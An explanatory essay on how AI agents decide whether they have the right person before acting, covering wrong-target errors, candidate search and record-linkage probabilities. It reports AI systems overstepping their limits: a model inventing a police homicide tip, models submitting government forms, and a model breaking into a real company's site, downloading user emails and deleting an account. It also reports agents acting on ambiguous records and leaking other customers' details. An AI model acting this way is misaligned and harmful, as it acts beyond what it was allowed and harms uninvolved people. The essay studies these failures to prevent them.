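# How sure an AI agent must be that it has the right person before it acts

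## What it means for an agent to have the right person

An employee asks an AI agent to email Alex about a product launch. The company directory lists two people named Alex: Alex Chen on the launch team and Alex Kumar in customer success. The employee means Chen, but the agent writes a sensible message, attaches the launch plan and sends both to Kumar. This is a wrong-person action, one directed at someone other than the person it was intended for. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) uses a shorter version of this example to introduce a kind of error that most tests of AI agents do not measure separately.

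An AI agent is a language model that can operate other software. Users give it instructions in ordinary language, usually referring to people by name or by a vaguer description, such as "the customer who called yesterday". The agent has to work out which person, account or record the user means. Anyone the user might mean is a candidate, and the details that distinguish candidates, such as a name, birth date, address or account number, are identifiers. Names are weak identifiers because many people have namesakes, other people with the same name.

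The agent has to estimate how likely it is that a candidate is the right person, and decide how sure it needs to be given what it is about to do.

### How agents reach people

A developer gives the model a list of tools, which are functions in other programs that need certain inputs. An email tool, for instance, needs a recipient's address, a subject and a body. The model reads the user's instruction, picks a tool, fills in the inputs, reads the result, and then either calls another tool or stops. If the user gives only the name "Alex" for the recipient, the agent has to decide which person that is during this process, often with nobody watching.

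Email is the most familiar way for an agent to affect a person. An agent with access to customer records can also change somebody's account. An agent that screens job or rental applicants may never contact them. It looks up records and writes a summary, and a human or another program acts on it. An agent with a web browser can fill in public authorities' online forms for complaints and tips. Publishing a claim about a named person can affect the most people, because readers may think it is about anyone with that name.

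Agents already contact outside organizations that never asked to hear from them. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of behavior. The model was running an automated test that required it to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and perform them, and one page had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic at length, the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.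 The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator, and it left the name and contact fields empty.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police found the submission in the site's tip records after Anthropic told them about it, and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Anthropic did not notice the tip until September 28, ten weeks after the model sent it. Police learned of it on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and called the delay unacceptable.

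Neither Anthropic nor the news coverage describes this as a misidentification, and the tip named nobody. Anthropic called the real-world impact of the cases it disclosed "minimal", which seems fair for a message that a spam filter or a person caught. But a model with a browser and loose instructions got invented text into a police tip system, and the same text box would have accepted a real person's name. Fortune mentions a separate case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting. Email access may also be enough for an agent to reach the authorities. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports one user's unconfirmed claim that ChatGPT wrote to the FBI from a linked Gmail account without permission.

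### Three questions about one applicant

In an invented case, a landlord uses an agent to screen applicants for an apartment. One applicant is Daniel Ortiz, born 14 March 1988, of Phoenix. The agent searches court records and finds one under the same name. The landlord may want to know about the record if it is Ortiz's, but if it belongs to another man with that name, Ortiz could lose the apartment over something he didn't do.

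Identification, verification and record matching are easy to confuse. Identification means working out who somebody is from a trace, such as the name on the court record, that any number of people could have left. Verification means checking whether a person is who they claim to be. The applicant says he is Daniel Ortiz, born on that date, and a driver's license or a passport can support his claim. Record matching means deciding whether two records, such as the rental application and the court record, concern the same person, using only what somebody wrote down at the time.

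Record matching matters most for the landlord's agent, and verifying Ortiz's identity does little to help with it. Ortiz can hand over his passport, sit for a face scan and prove that he is the Daniel Ortiz born on 14 March 1988, but the court record may still be somebody else's. Verification lets the agent trust the birth date on the application, but gives it no new information about the man in the court file.

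Emailing Alex is mostly an identification problem, with a short list of candidates. Computer scientists have long worked on both kinds of problem under other names. Entity linking connects a mention in a text to an entry in a knowledge base, and entity resolution finds the records in messy databases that refer to the same thing. Suresh Babu and Indukuri argue that agents change the setting more than the problem. Older systems mostly did this work offline, but an agent does it in the middle of a task, when a wrong answer can lead directly to a sent message or a deleted file. The agent must also choose between acting, holding off and asking.

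### The right action on the wrong person

An agent can choose the right action but apply it to the wrong person. Suppose a customer named Maria Lopez asks the company to close her account, and the agent closes the account of a different Maria Lopez. This error is different from choosing the wrong action, as when she asks for a refund and the agent closes her account.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri make the distinction exact. They write an action as

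$$a = \langle t, \hat{B}, x \rangle$$

where $t$ is the tool, $\hat{B}$ is the set of real-world things to which the agent has tied the words of the instruction, and $x$ is everything else, such as the text of a message. Let $t^*$ be the correct tool and $e^*$ the thing the user meant, and let $\hat{e}$ be the thing the agent picked. An entity binding failure, their term for "right tool, wrong target", happens when

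$$t = t^* \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{e} \neq e^*.$$

The Philadelphia tip does not fit this formula. The tip was invented, so the action would have been wrong whichever person the agent had chosen.

The two faults need different fixes, and the wrong target is also the harder one to notice. If an agent deletes a meeting that the user wanted to move, the log has a deletion in it where there should be none. If it emails the wrong Alex, the log has a valid tool, a valid address and a delivered message. A test that only checks whether the agent chose the right tool and filled in the blanks properly will pass it. (In Suresh Babu and Indukuri's own tests the agents never chose a wrong tool, yet they hit a wrong target in about a quarter of the runs where they had to act immediately.)

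Many actions need more than one correct target. "Send Alex the latest launch document" involves a person and a document, and if the agent sends it as a reply in an existing email thread, the thread is a third target. The action fails if any target is wrong. If an agent were 95% likely to get each of three targets right, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right about 86% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, since an agent that picks the wrong project will tend to get both the recipient and the document wrong.

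Entity binding failures are a broader class than wrong-person actions, because the target can also be a calendar event, a bug report or a company. *AI Test Targeted Real Companies After Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026) reported on an AI security test that reached real companies' systems. The boundary between the two classes is not always clear. If an agent emails the right customer but attaches another customer's file, it still sends out the wrong person's details.

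An agent that cannot tell which Alex the user means may guess and happen to pick the right one. By the formula above, it made no error. Suresh Babu and Indukuri nonetheless count an action as unsafe whenever the instruction and the available data do not single out one candidate, because the agent has chosen a target that the user never specified. This seems right for actions that are hard to undo. An agent that picks at random between two people will be right half the time, and those successes are no evidence that it should keep guessing.

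For the purpose of deciding whether to act, an agent has the right person when its evidence makes it likely enough that the candidate is the one the user meant. The match probability is the chance that a candidate is the right person, given the evidence. An action's identity threshold is the lowest match probability at which the action may go ahead.

### False matches and missed matches

An agent comparing two records can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it treats two different people as the same person, for example by putting a stranger's court record into Ortiz's file. In a missed match, it fails to see that two records belong to the same person, for example by discarding Ortiz's own record because a clerk typed the birth date incorrectly.

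Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. For example, the landlord's agent might screen a few hundred applicants and find 100 court records under their names, of which 40 belong to the applicants and 60 to namesakes. The numbers in the table are all invented to illustrate this pattern.

| What must agree before the agent accepts a record | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
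| Name only | 60 | 0 |
| Name and full birth date | 1 | 5 |
| Name, full birth date and current address | 0 | 22 |

Matching on the name alone misses none of the 40, at the price of pinning 60 strangers' records on applicants. Requiring the birth date gets rid of nearly all of the false matches, but five true records go too, because a court left the date out or got it wrong. Requiring the current address as well removes the last false match and costs another 17 true ones, mostly because people move. (The zero in the first row is also generous. A record under a misspelled name or a former surname would never have come up in the search.)

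The trade-off holds for a fixed body of evidence. If the agent can get more evidence, such as a middle name from the full court file, it may be able to reduce both errors at once. It can also ask instead of deciding. But an agent that asks too often is less useful, so Suresh Babu and Indukuri count over-clarification, which is asking when the target was already clear, as a separate fault.

A missed match harms the landlord, who may rent to somebody without knowing about a judgment against them, while a false match harms Ortiz. The landlord chooses the agent and perhaps its settings too, so without outside pressure the settings will probably lean toward accepting doubtful records as matches.

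### What makes an action consequential

An agent should be more certain that it has the right Alex before sending a termination letter than before opening a contact card, even though choosing the wrong Alex is the same mistake in both cases. Suresh Babu and Indukuri sort actions into four levels of risk: low (reading or retrieving), medium (drafting), high (sending, sharing or updating) and critical (deleting, cancelling or closing). They weight each wrong-target error by the risk of the action type.

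This is a reasonable starting point for office software, where the usual damage is a misdirected message or a lost file, but it works less well when a mistake affects the wrong person. The landlord's agent only reads court records and drafts a summary, which would rate as low or medium, but a man could lose a place to live because of its mistake. Reading the wrong patient's medical file is a breach of privacy even if the agent does nothing further. Because the verb is only a rough guide to the harm, it helps to consider the harm directly.

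Severity is how bad the action is for the person it affects. An unwanted calendar invitation is a nuisance, while an accusation to the police can lead to an arrest.

It also matters whether a mistake can be reversed. A company can reopen an account that it closed by mistake, but it can't undo the disclosure of a launch plan to the wrong Alex. Even when an action can be undone, someone has to notice the error while reversing it still helps. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the Philadelphia tip, and that delay would have been much more serious if the tip had named someone.

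The effect of a visible mistake depends on who sees it. Third parties who see a mistaken claim can repeat it or act on it, and a later correction may not reach them all, but the person whom the mistake concerns can object if they see it. The misdirected email is embarrassing, but Kumar will probably write back within the hour to say that it wasn't for him. A landlord sees a screening report but the applicant may not, so a mistake in it may go unchallenged.

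Finally, it matters whether the person harmed is a stranger to the request. A user whose account the agent has made a mistake in knows that an agent was at work, has some idea what it was supposed to do, and can complain to whoever runs it. A stranger has none of these advantages. Ortiz falls between the two. He filled in the application, so he knows the landlord is checking on him, but he didn't give the agent its instructions and doesn't see what it finds. He can't explain that the court record belongs to another man unless somebody shows it to him.

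## Finding everyone the name could refer to

A user asks an AI agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent searches the reservations by passenger name, finds one and cancels it. If the search missed a second Sophia Silva in the system, the agent may have cancelled the wrong person's flight, and the single result gave it no sign that the name was ambiguous.

An agent has to list the candidates before it weighs them, because even a careful comparison of birth dates and addresses covers only the records its search returned. If two people share a name and the search returns only one of their records, that record usually looks right, because the name matches and nothing contradicts it. The agent needs some sign of the other record before it has reason to doubt this one.

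In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by keeping the user's request fixed and changing what the agent's search tool returned.

### What a search result lets the agent know

If two reservations match the name, a search tool can return only the first, return the first with a note that others may exist, return one with a count such as "total_matches: 2", or return both. The developer can also put the note in the tool's description, which the model reads before it starts, instead of in the search result.

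Before it goes ahead, the agent needs to know whether exactly one reservation fits. It can tell from a full list or a count, although after a count it has to make another search call to see the second record. A first-match search doesn't show this, with or without a note, because it returns one reservation whether the system holds one match or five. To be safe, an agent using such a search would have to ask the user every time, even when there is only one Sophia Silva.

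### Listed records and counted records

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 task templates across 14 domains, including the Silva request. In each, the agent gets an instruction that names a record. It also gets three tools: one for searching, one for opening a record by its ID, and one for taking an action with a permanent effect. The system prompt states only the agent's role, such as travel assistant. Each agent ran every template five times per condition, for 80 runs per condition, and the researchers counted the runs in which it took the action. When two records fit equally well, acting counts as a mistake.

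The tests covered 36 earlier agents from many vendors and, separately, the newest Claude and GPT models available in October 2026. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent acted.

| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record exists, and the search lists it | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Two exist: first match only | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
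| Two exist: first match, with a note | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| Two exist: first match, limit stated in the tool description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| Two exist: one match and a count | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two exist: every match | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 36 earlier agents, 23 still acted in more than half of their runs when given a count, compared with 6 when given a full list.

When the researchers asked separately how many records fit, most agents could answer correctly, but most of those still acted in at least a quarter of their runs. Some models even cited the count in their written reasoning before acting.

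Earlier agents acted in 72 of the 855 runs (8%) where they opened the second record, and in 1,496 of the 2,025 runs (74%) where they didn't. The agents chose whether to open it, and a generally cautious model might both open the record and hold back from acting, so the comparison can't show that opening it caused the restraint. One model's results do suggest that it did. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%. It still acted nearly every time when only one record matched.

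Agents did worse when the user reassured them. The researchers added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" to the request, although the search counted two. Among the 18 agents that act reliably on a single record, the acting rate rose from 65% to 78%. GLM-4.7 opened the second record in 79% of runs without that sentence and 5% with it, and its acting rate rose from 9% to 95%.

False claims about the record an agent was about to act on had the opposite effect. When users said that a folder was empty but its record showed one item, agents were much less likely to delete it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents check a claim against the record they are about to act on, but accept claims about other records without checking. This is a problem for identifying the right person, because "there is only one" is always a claim about other records.

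An agent can act wrongly even when it has the full list of matches. When an instruction named a unique record and then an ambiguous one (such as "cancel Daniel Okafor's flight, and Sophia Silva's too"), 29 of the 36 agents acted on the ambiguous part in at least a third of runs. In 87% of the runs where an agent did so, it acted on both matches, so both Sophia Silvas would lose their flights.

Better models follow up signs that someone else might be meant. When a search counted a second record, the newest models always opened it and never acted. With only a note that someone else might be meant, they asked in most runs. But when the search returned the first match without indicating that there were others, they acted in 93 to 100% of runs, about as often as when only one record existed.

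### Why a better agent cannot fix this by itself

Zhao and colleagues prove that this is a limit on any agent. Imagine two worlds with the same instruction. One has a single Sophia Silva and the other has two, but every search that the agent may run gives the same results in both. Let $\alpha_w(\pi)$ be the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ (its model, prompt and any added checks) acts in world $w$ before it asks its first question. If the worlds are $w$ and $w'$, then for every policy

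$$\alpha_w(\pi) = \alpha_{w'}(\pi).$$

The proof goes move by move. The agent's first move depends only on the instruction, which is the same in both worlds. The result of that move has the same distribution in both, so the second move does too, and so on until the agent either acts or asks. If the worlds differ slightly, the acting rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between the transcripts, which is the largest gap between the probability of any set of transcripts in one world and its probability in the other.

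The same argument applies to added checks. If the search returns only the first match, a line in the prompt or a second model that reviews the transcript must reduce acting by the same amount whether there is one Sophia Silva or two. It can therefore protect the second Sophia Silva only by also obstructing a user who is the only one with that name. The experiments fit this. One prompt line told agents not to choose for the user if a description fits more than one record. When the search reported the number of matches, this line cut the earlier agents' acting rate from 54% to 9%. When the search returned only the first match, it cut acting on a single record by more than 20 percentage points for 23 of the 36 agents, but no agent's acting rate differed by more than 9 points between one record and two.

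The result applies only before the agent asks its first question, and only to the searches it already has. The agent can get past this limit by asking the user a question whose answer distinguishes the candidates, or a developer can give it a better search tool.

### Two customers with the same name and zip code

Zhao and colleagues studied how a hidden namesake affects agents in longer conversations using tau-bench, a standard test in which agents serve simulated retail customers. Its lookup tool returns the first customer who matches a given name and zip code. The released test doesn't expose this weakness because no two of its 500 customers share both details. The researchers modified 87 tasks by adding a second customer with the requester's name and zip code but a different street, email address and orders. Thirteen earlier agents ran these tasks, with a language model playing the customer.

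When the requester's namesake came first in the database, the agents changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations, mostly without questioning whose account it was. In 93%, they told the requester something found only in the namesake's records, such as an email address or an order number. They completed 10% of the tasks, down from 65% with no namesake. Two of the newest models did little better at avoiding wrong changes. Claude Opus 5.5 made them in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40. When the requester came first in the database, the earlier agents made no wrong changes.

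The researchers then compared four lookups, this time with a simulated customer who would give a street address if asked. The figures are percentages of conversations. The rows for the two lookups that return every match are averages over both database orders.

| Lookup | Wrong account changed | Other customer's details leaked | Other customer's street named | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
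| No namesake in the database | – | – | – | 66.0 |
| First match only, namesake first | 25.8 | 92.0 | 28.1 | 11.8 |
| First match only, both orders averaged | 12.9 | 46.0 | 14.2 | 38.4 |
| Every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 11.1 | 54.9 |
| Every match, with streets partly masked | 0.9 | 7.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Street check | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 |

Returning every match prevented most of the wrong changes, but agents then tended to read both customers' profiles to tell them apart, and details from the wrong profile ended up in the conversation. The masked lookup showed each candidate's street with part of the house number hidden, as in "7** Park Avenue". With it, agents rarely picked the wrong account, but they read the options out to the customer, which revealed another person's street.

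With the street check, the tool reports that two users match and requests a street address. It returns an account ID only when the street the customer supplies matches one of them. This tells the agent which detail separates the candidates. Because the server withholds both records until it has that detail, the agent can't overlook a second match or leak either record. The zeros follow from this design, so the real finding is that the extra question barely lowered the completion rate. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from naming the right detail, because it included no agent that could see every match and was told to ask for the street.

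It matters which detail the agent asks about. In 59 of the 87 original tasks, the customer could offer only a name and zip code, and both customers shared these, so asking about them couldn't tell the two apart. The two newest models made 14 wrong changes after openly questioning whether they had the right account. None of these changes came after an answer that singled out the account, and ten came after an answer that couldn't have done so.

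A real company would also quickly run into the limits of the street check. It finds the account that fits what the speaker says, but a neighbor or former partner knows the street too, so Zhao and colleagues say that a deployment also needs authentication. They tested only invented customers who tell the truth and know their street. A customer who has moved may give a street that the database doesn't have. A father and son with the same name at the same address would both match, and the tool would return an error, which is safe but leaves them unable to proceed.

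### How often real tools hide the other matches

Zhao and colleagues had a Gemini model read the source code of 418 lookup tools to see whether deployed tools have this problem. The tools came from agent toolkits, five benchmarks and servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Many tools cap the number of results. Among the capped tools from servers and toolkits, 85 (40%) didn't indicate that more records existed. For 73 of those 85, the underlying service provided this information, but the tool's code discarded it. For instance, one tool for listing customers of the payments company Stripe drops a field called "has_more". None of the 82 capped benchmark tools indicated that more records existed either.

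This is less of a problem when only two customers share a name, because nearly all the server and toolkit tools that silently cap their results allow at least ten, so both customers would appear. Only 4 of the 418 tools clearly return just the first match for something that several records can share, and three of those are in benchmarks. The researchers chose the tools by hand, so the survey can't show how common the problem is in general.

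Ten results is not many for a common name, though. The landlord's agent from the earlier example might search a national court index for Daniel Ortiz and get only the first ten of sixty men. If the results don't show that the list was cut off, the agent may compare those ten carefully and pick the closest match, even if the right man is among the other fifty.

### The look-or-ask standard

Zhao and colleagues propose a rule for when an agent may act. Every instruction rests on assumptions. Some are in the wording ("the reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that there is one), and the user states others outright. Under what they call the look-or-ask standard, the agent must deal with each assumption in one of three ways. It can see that the assumption holds, get an answer about it from the user, or disclose it to the user while the action can still be undone. In symbols, an action $a$ on an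 instruction $u$ is licensed if and only if

$$\Pi(u) \subseteq K \cup (Q_a \cap V_a) \cup D_a.$$

Here $\Pi(u)$ is the set of assumptions behind the instruction, and $K$ contains those that are true in every situation that could have produced what the agent observed. The set $Q_a$ contains the assumptions the agent raised with the user as open questions. $V_a$ contains those the user then settled in favor of the action or told the agent to proceed on anyway, and $D_a$ contains those the agent disclosed in time.

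The rule comes from linguistics. Listeners normally go along with what a speaker takes for granted unless somebody objects, and a search result showing two Silvas serves as an objection. American agency law has long applied a similar rule to human agents. An agent who should realize that an instruction can be read in conflicting ways ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

In practice, disclosure is the weakest of the permitted routes. When the researchers gave 13 earlier agents an action that could be undone, the agents that had held back acted more often. But of the 12 that acted under a count, 11 mentioned the other record in at most half of those runs. A developer who relies on disclosure should have the software produce the notice.

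The standard also doesn't depend on how likely a namesake is. If the search tool returns only the first match, an agent must ask about an unusual name in a list of fifty customers just as it must ask about John Smith in a list of a million. For permanent actions, this strictness adds few questions once the tool lists every match, because the agent then asks only when more than one person matches the name. For a reminder or a draft, it seems excessive, and a threshold on the probability of a correct match would work better.

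A harder problem is that the agent can find only people who are in the index. If a complete search of an airline's records returns one Sophia Silva, that is nearly enough to identify the right person, since the user presumably booked with that airline. A single Daniel Ortiz in a complete search of court records is much weaker evidence, because most applicants have no court record. The only Ortiz in the index could easily be a stranger, so the agent has to allow for people with the same name who aren't in it.

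### The fictional company that turned out to exist

In 2026 an incomplete search for existing uses of a name led an AI model to attack a real company. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, had built an exercise in which a model breaks into a made-up company and retrieves a hidden piece of information. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its staff normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to an existing company or website. This time the check missed a little-known domain. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model, Claude Opus 4.7, was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In four runs the model found the real company's website, broke in, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

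Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for part of a simulation, but it revised that account in a longer assessment. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model recognized that this company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise anyway, because the name matched and the site was reachable. It then downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

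The model had a better identifier than the name. Irregular says the instructions included the target's internal network addresses, which the real website didn't have. After failing for a long time, the model went by the matching name despite the mismatched addresses. People-search agents could plausibly make the same mistake, accepting the closest match when they can't find the right person.

Anthropic also replayed the run with altered evidence. Adding a registration record that showed a years-old business barely changed how often the model engaged the site (69% of replays before, 67% after), because the model already accepted that the target existed. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model assumed, without checking, that this target was the one the exercise meant, and it questioned ownership or permission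 in only 1.5% of replays. Under the look-or-ask standard, it should have stopped and asked.

This case involved a company rather than a person, and the model had instructions to break into something, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents do this. The failed background check applies more widely. A search that finds no one with a name does not prove that no one has it, and Irregular now recommends repeating the check before each run because people keep registering new domains.

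### A procedure for candidate search

The steps below use the landlord's search for court records on Daniel Ortiz, but most apply to any search for a person.

1. Find out how the search tool behaves before relying on it. Look for a cap, a count and a way to get further pages, and try a name that several people in the index are known to share. If the tool returns one of them and no sign of the rest, a single result from it settles nothing. Search every system in which the person could appear, since Suresh Babu and Indukuri include names that recur across systems among the ambiguities that agents face.

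2. Settle who the person is before collecting material about them. Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, describes a tool that builds profiles of named experts from public sources, and it identifies the person before it searches for their work. Later checks may not catch an error at this stage. The tool compares each quotation with its source text, but as Kassis points out, a quotation can match perfectly and still come from a record about somebody else.

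3. Search under every form of the name. *MediaGraph* (2026), a study of Indian news coverage, converts names to lower case and strips punctuation, possessives and honorifics before comparing them. For people, add initials, nicknames, likely typing errors, alternative transliterations and both orders of a double surname. No spelling rule will connect Ortiz to a surname that he used before marriage, so the application form should ask for former names.

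4. Expect the list to grow, and use context to shorten it. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, studied research papers that share a name. Ignoring capital letters put 148 papers called PRISM into one group, 21 more than the all-capitals spelling alone. Across such groups, a keyword search picked the right paper 30.8% of the time from the name and 70.6% once it also had three terms from the paper's abstract. The improvement is large, but it still leaves the wrong paper on top in almost three cases out of ten.

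5. Be slow to merge entries that look like the same person. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), which tests assistants' memory, treats two names as one if all the words of one appear in the other, so that "halcyon" and "the halcyon" become a single project. That is sensible for projects. Applied to people, it would merge Daniel Ortiz with Daniel Luis Ortiz, who may be his cousin.

6. Keep all the remaining candidates until something separates them. *Time and Space* (2026) gives the example of a user who calls both a mother and a mother-in-law "mom". A bank transfer marked "mom living expenses" makes it likelier that the payee is one of them, but doesn't say which. If the software picks one at first sight and stores the link, nothing later distinguishes that guess from a fact.

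7. Put "none of these" on the list. *Follow the Entities* (2026) instructs a model to link a name in a document to an existing entry, create a new entry or leave the name unresolved. It warns the model that the registry is incomplete and that neither a similar name nor a high search rank proves identity. The landlord's agent should be able to report that it found three men called Daniel Ortiz and has no good reason to think that any of them is the applicant.

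8. Let the number of candidates left decide what happens next. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) proposes that business software accept a unique match that the user has permission to see, ask when several remain, and stop when there are none. One detail needs care. If the software removes the records that the user may not see before it counts, a second Ortiz can vanish and the first will look unique. Counting before filtering avoids this, although it may reveal that a restricted record exists.

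9. Ask for a detail that differs between the candidates. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) has agents ask about one detail at a time, so that the answer is easy to use. An employee can safely choose between "Alex Chen, launch team" and "Alex Kumar, customer success". When the candidates are strangers to the person answering, the agent should ask for a birth date or street without reading out the ones on file.

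## Turning matching details into a probability

The landlord's agent has searched the whole court index and found a record for a Daniel Ortiz of Phoenix, born in 1988. The applicant has the same name, city and birth year. With the invented but plausible numbers used below, the chance that the record is his is only about 27%, though most people would feel fairly sure that it was. If the record gave a full birth date and it matched, the chance would be above 99%.

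The method behind these figures comes from record linkage, the statistical study of matching records. In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues used a computer to link 34,138 births in British Columbia to a file of 114,471 marriages, for a study of hereditary disease and family size. They had to rely on names, initials, birthplaces and ages, and about a tenth of the correct pairs disagreed on at least one of the main details. Fellegi and Sunter turned the approach into a mathematical model in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), and linkage software still uses it.

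### Two numbers for each field

The model compares two records one field at a time, using two probabilities for each field. The m-probability is how often the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and the u-probability is how often it agrees when they belong to different people. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the free linkage program Splink, describes m as mainly a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. For a birth date, m is slightly below 1 because clerks make typing errors. For sex, u is about one half because two strangers have the same sex about half the time.

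Dividing m by u gives the strength of the evidence when a field agrees. Resnick, in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, uses birth month as an example. Two strangers share a birth month about one time in 12 (u), while two records of the same person nearly always show the same month (m). If m is 0.96, a shared birth month multiplies the odds of a match by about 11.5.

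Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says to start with the prior odds and multiply by the ratio for each field:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \times \frac{m_1}{u_1} \times \frac{m_2}{u_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{m_k}{u_k}$$

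Here $P$ is the match probability, $\lambda$ is the prior (the probability of a match before anyone compares the fields) and $k$ is the number of fields. A probability equals its odds divided by one plus the odds.

Many programs add the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, which gives the same result. The logarithm of a field's ratio is its weight. In base 2, each extra point of weight doubles the odds, so 4 points correspond to odds of 16 to 1, and 10 points to roughly 1,000 to 1.

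### The Ortiz calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. The court index holds 1,000,000 records, and before searching it, the agent puts the chance that the applicant has a record there at 5%. The agent has no reason yet to favor one record over another, so the prior probability that any given record is the applicant's is 0.05 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 20 million.

| Field | m | u | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Weight | Disagreement multiplies the odds by | Weight |
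|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 0.95 | 1/20,000 | 19,000 | +14.2 | 0.05 | −4.3 |
| Birth year | 0.98 | 1/50 | 49 | +5.6 | 0.02 | −5.6 |
| City | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | +3.0 | 0.22 | −2.2 |
| Full birth date | 0.97 | 1/18,250 | 17,702 | +14.1 | 0.03 | −5.1 |

If the name, birth year and city all agree, the odds are

$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 19{,}000 \times 49 \times 8 \approx 0.37$$

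and the match probability is 0.37 / 1.37, or about 27%. The three details multiply the odds by more than seven million, but the odds started at 20 million to 1 against.

The full birth date takes the place of the birth year, because counting both would count the year twice. The odds are then

$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 19{,}000 \times 17{,}702 \times 8 \approx 134.5$$

which gives a match probability of about 99.3%.

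The prior matters as much as the fields. If Ortiz had written on his application that he had one record in this index, the prior for each record would be 1 in a million, and the same name, birth year and city would give a probability of 88% instead of 27%. Splink's guide notes that the prior depends on the number of records and on how much the two sets of people overlap. An agent therefore can't assume that a prior from one database suits another.

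### How disagreement lowers the odds

When a field disagrees, the ratio becomes $(1-m)/(1-u)$. This is below 1 whenever $m$ is larger than $u$, so a disagreement lowers the odds, especially for fields that rarely contain errors.

If the name and full birth date agree but the court record lists a different city, Tucson, the match probability drops from 99.3% to only 79%, because people move. If the name and city agree but the full birth date doesn't, the probability is about 0.02%. A clerk could have mistyped the date, but the record is far more likely to belong to someone else with the same name.

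Fellegi and Sunter give a missing field a weight of zero, so unlike a disagreement, it doesn't change the odds. If the court record has no birth date, the name and city alone give Ortiz a match probability of less than 1%.

A matching program can mistake two people for one if it gives conflicting details too little weight. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national ID numbers, fathers' names and home cities. A rule-based matcher that had been used to screen real sanctions data scored the pair at 0.98 out of 1, largely because the names and country agreed. In the Fellegi–Sunter model, the differing ID numbers alone would count heavily against a match, because two records of the same man should almost always show the same number.

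### Close spellings

Fields often agree only partly, for example if a court clerk wrote "Daniel Ortis". The usual solution is to give the field several levels of agreement, each with its own m and u. In the example, the name could agree exactly (m 0.95, u 1/20,000), be spelled almost the same (m 0.03, u 1/5,000) or differ (the remainder). An almost identical spelling multiplies the odds by 150, compared with 19,000 for an exact match. If the full birth date and city also agree, the "Daniel Ortis" record has a match probability of about 52%.

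Programs need a way to decide which spellings count as close. Newcombe and colleagues used Soundex, a code made of a name's first letter and three digits, which often stays the same when the spelling changes. It cut the links they lost to misspelled surnames by roughly two thirds. Newer programs measure how similar two strings of letters are. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) points out a weakness in one common measure, which gives "Robert" and "Roberta" 0.97 out of 1 but "Robert" and "Bob" only 0.50. Robert and Roberta are probably two people, while Robert and Bob could easily be the same person, so the agent needs its list of nicknames when it compares names as well as when it searches.

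### Why a rare name counts for more

The u-probability for names in general is an average over common and rare ones. It is better to use the frequency of the particular name. If a share $p$ of the population has that name, two records of one person will both show it with a probability of about $p$. Two records of different people will both show it with a probability of about $p^2$. The ratio is therefore

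$$\frac{p}{p^2} = \frac{1}{p}$$

so a name that one person in 20,000 has multiplies the odds by 20,000, before any allowance for errors. (Multiplying by an m of 0.95 gives the 19,000 in the table.) If the applicant had a name that only one person in two million has, the same agreement on birth year and city would give 97% instead of 27%. With a name that one person in 2,000 has, it would give less than 4%.

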